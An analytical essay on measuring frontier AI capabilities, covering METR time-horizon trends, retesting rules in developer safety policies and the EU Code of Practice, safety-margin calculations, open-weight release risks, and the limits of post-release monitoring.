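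The growth rate is uncertain. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 when METR changed its set of tasks in January. That raises the estimated growth rate from about tenfold a year to about 17-fold. An essay on the update, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were spending a sizeable share of their computing on reinforcement learning (training with rewards). METR's November figure still amounts to tenfold growth a year, so there is no clear sign of that slowdown yet.

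Progress on METR's tasks may also overstate progress in ordinary work. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. He finds that the models complete much shorter tasks in real use than the extrapolations predict, and that the gap is growing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also found models weak at tasks that require judgment. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

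These findings are less reassuring about hacking than about tasks such as planning a research programme. An attacker can usually see whether an attack worked, so hacking resembles the checkable tasks on which models have improved fastest.

### Why stronger models are harder to measure

To find the longest task a model can do, testers need tasks that it fails. If it passes almost everything, they know its limit is high but not how high. METR's earlier set of tasks reached this point in the spring of 2026, and the group warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

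*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR, where Cotra works, estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. A regulator with a danger threshold of 40 hours could not have told from this estimate whether the model was far below the threshold or well above it.

Marcus replies that METR's tasks would still be hard enough if it demanded success 80% or 95% of the time instead of 50%. A higher threshold would help measure reliability, but it would be less useful to a regulator who wants to know what a model can do occasionally. METR adds that measuring a 99% time horizon would require many more tasks, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

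Longer tasks are the obvious solution, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers adding 50 tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two specialists attempt each one would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. If time horizons keep growing tenfold a year, the same exercise a year later would need 320-hour tasks and 32,000 hours of work. Each attempt would take a person eight working weeks, during which the frontier's time horizon would grow by about 40%.

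METR already lacks reliable human times for some tasks and relies instead on experts' estimates or on how long its own quality checks took. Cotra notes that this is more common for long tasks, which matter most for the strongest models. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks, so testers can no longer use human performance on those tasks as a level that models have yet to reach.

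Open-ended tasks are harder for models to exhaust, but somebody has to judge the answers. METR's staff could tell that the AI-designed evaluations were poor. They might disagree much more about good ones, and they can't grade thousands of them.

Testers' time also limits how often they can measure. METR runs each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in total, and a time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. The version of its results page last updated in May had no figures for some recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. The harder tasks METR introduced in November have extended the chart's useful life, but at the current pace those too could become too easy for models within months.

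### When should developers test again?

Retesting at a fixed interval is the simplest rule, and it catches improvements that outsiders make without the developer's knowledge. But the interval can easily be too long. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by 30 countries, began publishing interim updates in 2025 because a yearly report couldn't keep up with AI progress (Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*).

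A second approach is to retest after a set increase in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better training methods. This makes sense during training, because the developer can plan each test in advance. It would have missed Poetiq's improvement to Gemini 3 Pro, which didn't involve training the model. It also works only if dangerous abilities grow gradually enough to appear in one of the tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its assessment the possibility that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

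Developers have moved away from compute triggers. The table compares their earlier and later rules. The later rules for OpenAI and Google DeepMind are those METR recorded in December 2025.

| Developer | Earlier trigger | Later rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation | Risk reports every three to six months |
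| OpenAI | A more than twofold increase in effective compute | Every frontier model planned for release, large advances in agents (including those used only internally), and significant changes such as allowing fine-tuning |
| Google DeepMind | A sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of progress in fine-tuning | Meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance |

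Anthropic's old rule was unusually good at catching gains after release, because it required a new assessment after six months of better elicitation, even if the model hadn't changed. Its current reports are more frequent, but a developer can write a report without running a new trial. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new policy a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. By August 2026, Anthropic had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such updates may be sensible, but they make it harder to tell whether a model has become more dangerous or the threshold has changed.

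Rules that require new tests only after a material change avoid pointless testing, but they let the developer decide what counts as material. They can also be circular. Google DeepMind runs capability tests to look for increases in performance, but if those tests use an old scaffold, they may not reveal the increase that should prompt testing with a better scaffold. To reduce this problem, Naver, a South Korean company, planned to assess its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold.

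The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* also requires signatories to update their Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. Those grounds can include further training, new tools, more test-time compute, serious incidents and better evaluation methods. The Code doesn't specifically mention an outsider's scaffold, but one that nearly doubled a model's score on a dangerous task should clearly count.

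A developer that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before putting the change on the market. If something else makes a new assessment necessary, the Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" to finish it. The developer can reuse any part of an earlier assessment that is still appropriate, so an updated report need not involve a new trial.

For a signatory's most capable models, the Code also requires an updated report at least every six months. A developer is exempt if it will release a more capable model within a month, if the current model is "similarly safe" to a reference model, or if the current model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed since the last report. The last exemption is risky because a developer can't know that nothing has changed unless it has tried the best new methods. The AI Office could reasonably ask for evidence that the developer has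 tried them.

The Code's most useful provision here may be its requirement that each Model Report list the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's justification would no longer hold. For the network test, the developer might list an outside team breaking into more than 15% of similar networks, or the price of an attempt falling by half. A regulator could then check for those conditions instead of arguing afterwards about whether a change was material.

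### How long a safety margin lasts

If the score rises at a steady rate, a safety margin lasts for

t = (T − s − e) / g

where T is the danger threshold, s is the measured score, e is the allowance for error and g is the expected gain per month.

Suppose a model breaks into 12% of test networks, the danger threshold is 30% and the developer allows 5 points for error. That leaves 13 points for later gains. To estimate g, the monthly gain, the developer retests an older model six months after its release, using the latest scaffolds, and finds that its score has risen from 8% to 20%, or 2 points a month. At that rate the margin lasts 6.5 months, just long enough for a six-month interval between tests.

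Suppose another old model gained 21 points in six months, or 3.5 a month. At that rate the margin lasts 3.7 months. If a trial takes a month, the developer has to start the next one less than three months after the last result. Otherwise it should add safeguards now. Using the faster rate is safer, because a margin based on the average gain would be too small for many models.

Assuming steady gains is convenient but sometimes wrong. A jump as large as the one from Poetiq's scaffold would have used up the 13-point margin at once. Retesting old models gives a developer some evidence about how common such jumps are. It also takes less work than building new tests, since the tasks already exist.

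A developer may want its safety argument to cover its next models too. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an evaluation of GPT-5 that considered the risk from both GPT-5 and near-future models. A developer can use METR's trend to estimate how long such an argument will hold. If the latest model has a 10-hour time horizon and the developer considers 40 hours dangerous, the difference is two doublings, or about 7 months at the current pace.

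That pace may increase. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined both public and unreleased models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes its central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development.) METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence. But if the doubling time halved, the 7-month margin would last less than 4 months.

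Forecasters also have trouble predicting how quickly performance will improve. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then. A developer that changed its margin after every surprising result could easily make the margin worse.

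### Models that anyone can download

A developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the parameters, so people can run and fine-tune the model on their own computers. If a later trial produces an alarming result, the developer can stop distributing the model but can't retrieve the copies people already have. The power to order a recall therefore has little effect on open-weight models, though it matters a great deal for models offered only through a website. The EU Code's security requirements, which are meant to prevent theft of the parameters, also end once the parameters are public.

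In the earlier example, the safety margin ran out after 6.5 months. The developer of a closed model could retest it in the fifth month and restrict it if necessary. An open-weight model would also pass the danger threshold at 6.5 months, but nobody could restrict it. Its margin therefore has to last for as long as people might misuse the model. During that time, others may fine-tune it with better data, including answers from much stronger models.

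Developers cannot predict several years of improvements, but they can make the trial harder, for example by giving the testers ten times the fine-tuning budget of a current attacker. OpenAI instead compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss with open-weight models that were already public. If every developer makes the same comparison, a series of releases could lead to a dangerous model without any one of them appearing to increase risk by much.

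Developers can also delay publishing the parameters, which the EU Code gives as an example of a safety measure. A developer could offer the model through its own website for six months, see what users and outside testers can do with it, and then decide whether to publish. The developer would lose some customers and annoy researchers who want to study the model, but the delay could reveal early gains while the developer can still respond.

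Open-weight models also limit how long restrictions on closed models can help. DeepSeek estimated that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models at its release in spring 2026, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. If a trial finds a dangerous ability in the best closed model, defenders may have only a few months before a model with a similar ability can be downloaded. The gap for a particular ability could be longer or shorter than the overall gap.

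### Could monitoring replace trials before release?

There is a good case for relying on evidence gathered after release, because millions of users try far more methods than any team of testers, and they work on real tasks with current tools. A developer that monitors how people use its model doesn't have to guess which scaffolds they will invent.

OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of its coding agents on staff research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. A single benchmark score would not show that variation. The increases reflect newer models as well as better use of existing ones, so they don't show how much any one model's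 success rate rose.

The main objection to monitoring is that it reveals an ability only after people have it. This is tolerable if the harm is small or reversible. For example, if a model is better than expected at writing spam, the developer can block the accounts responsible and improve its filters. But if the model helps somebody make a biological weapon, discovering this from the developer's records would be too late.

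Ordinary use is also a poor guide to maximum performance. Most customers never attempt a dangerous task, and the model refuses many of those who do. A year without incidents might mean that the model lacks the ability, that its safeguards work or that nobody skilled has tried. The developer can't see what people do with a stolen copy or an open-weight model. It can look for signs of such use in public forums, code repositories and known malware, as the EU Code suggests, but careful criminals will leave few signs.

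Monitoring can't replace a trial before release when the possible harm is severe and irreversible. It is much better suited to deciding when to repeat the trial. The EU Code uses it this way, requiring signatories to monitor their models partly to find out whether the Model Report needs an update.

The Code's suggested methods include public leaderboards, where anyone can submit a result. Poetiq's improvement became known this way, at little cost to Google. A public leaderboard for biological weapons would be dangerous, because it would reward people for discovering harmful methods and publicizing how well they work. A regulator could instead run a private one, with vetted teams, secure computers and a prize for any method that substantially beats the developer's reported maximum.
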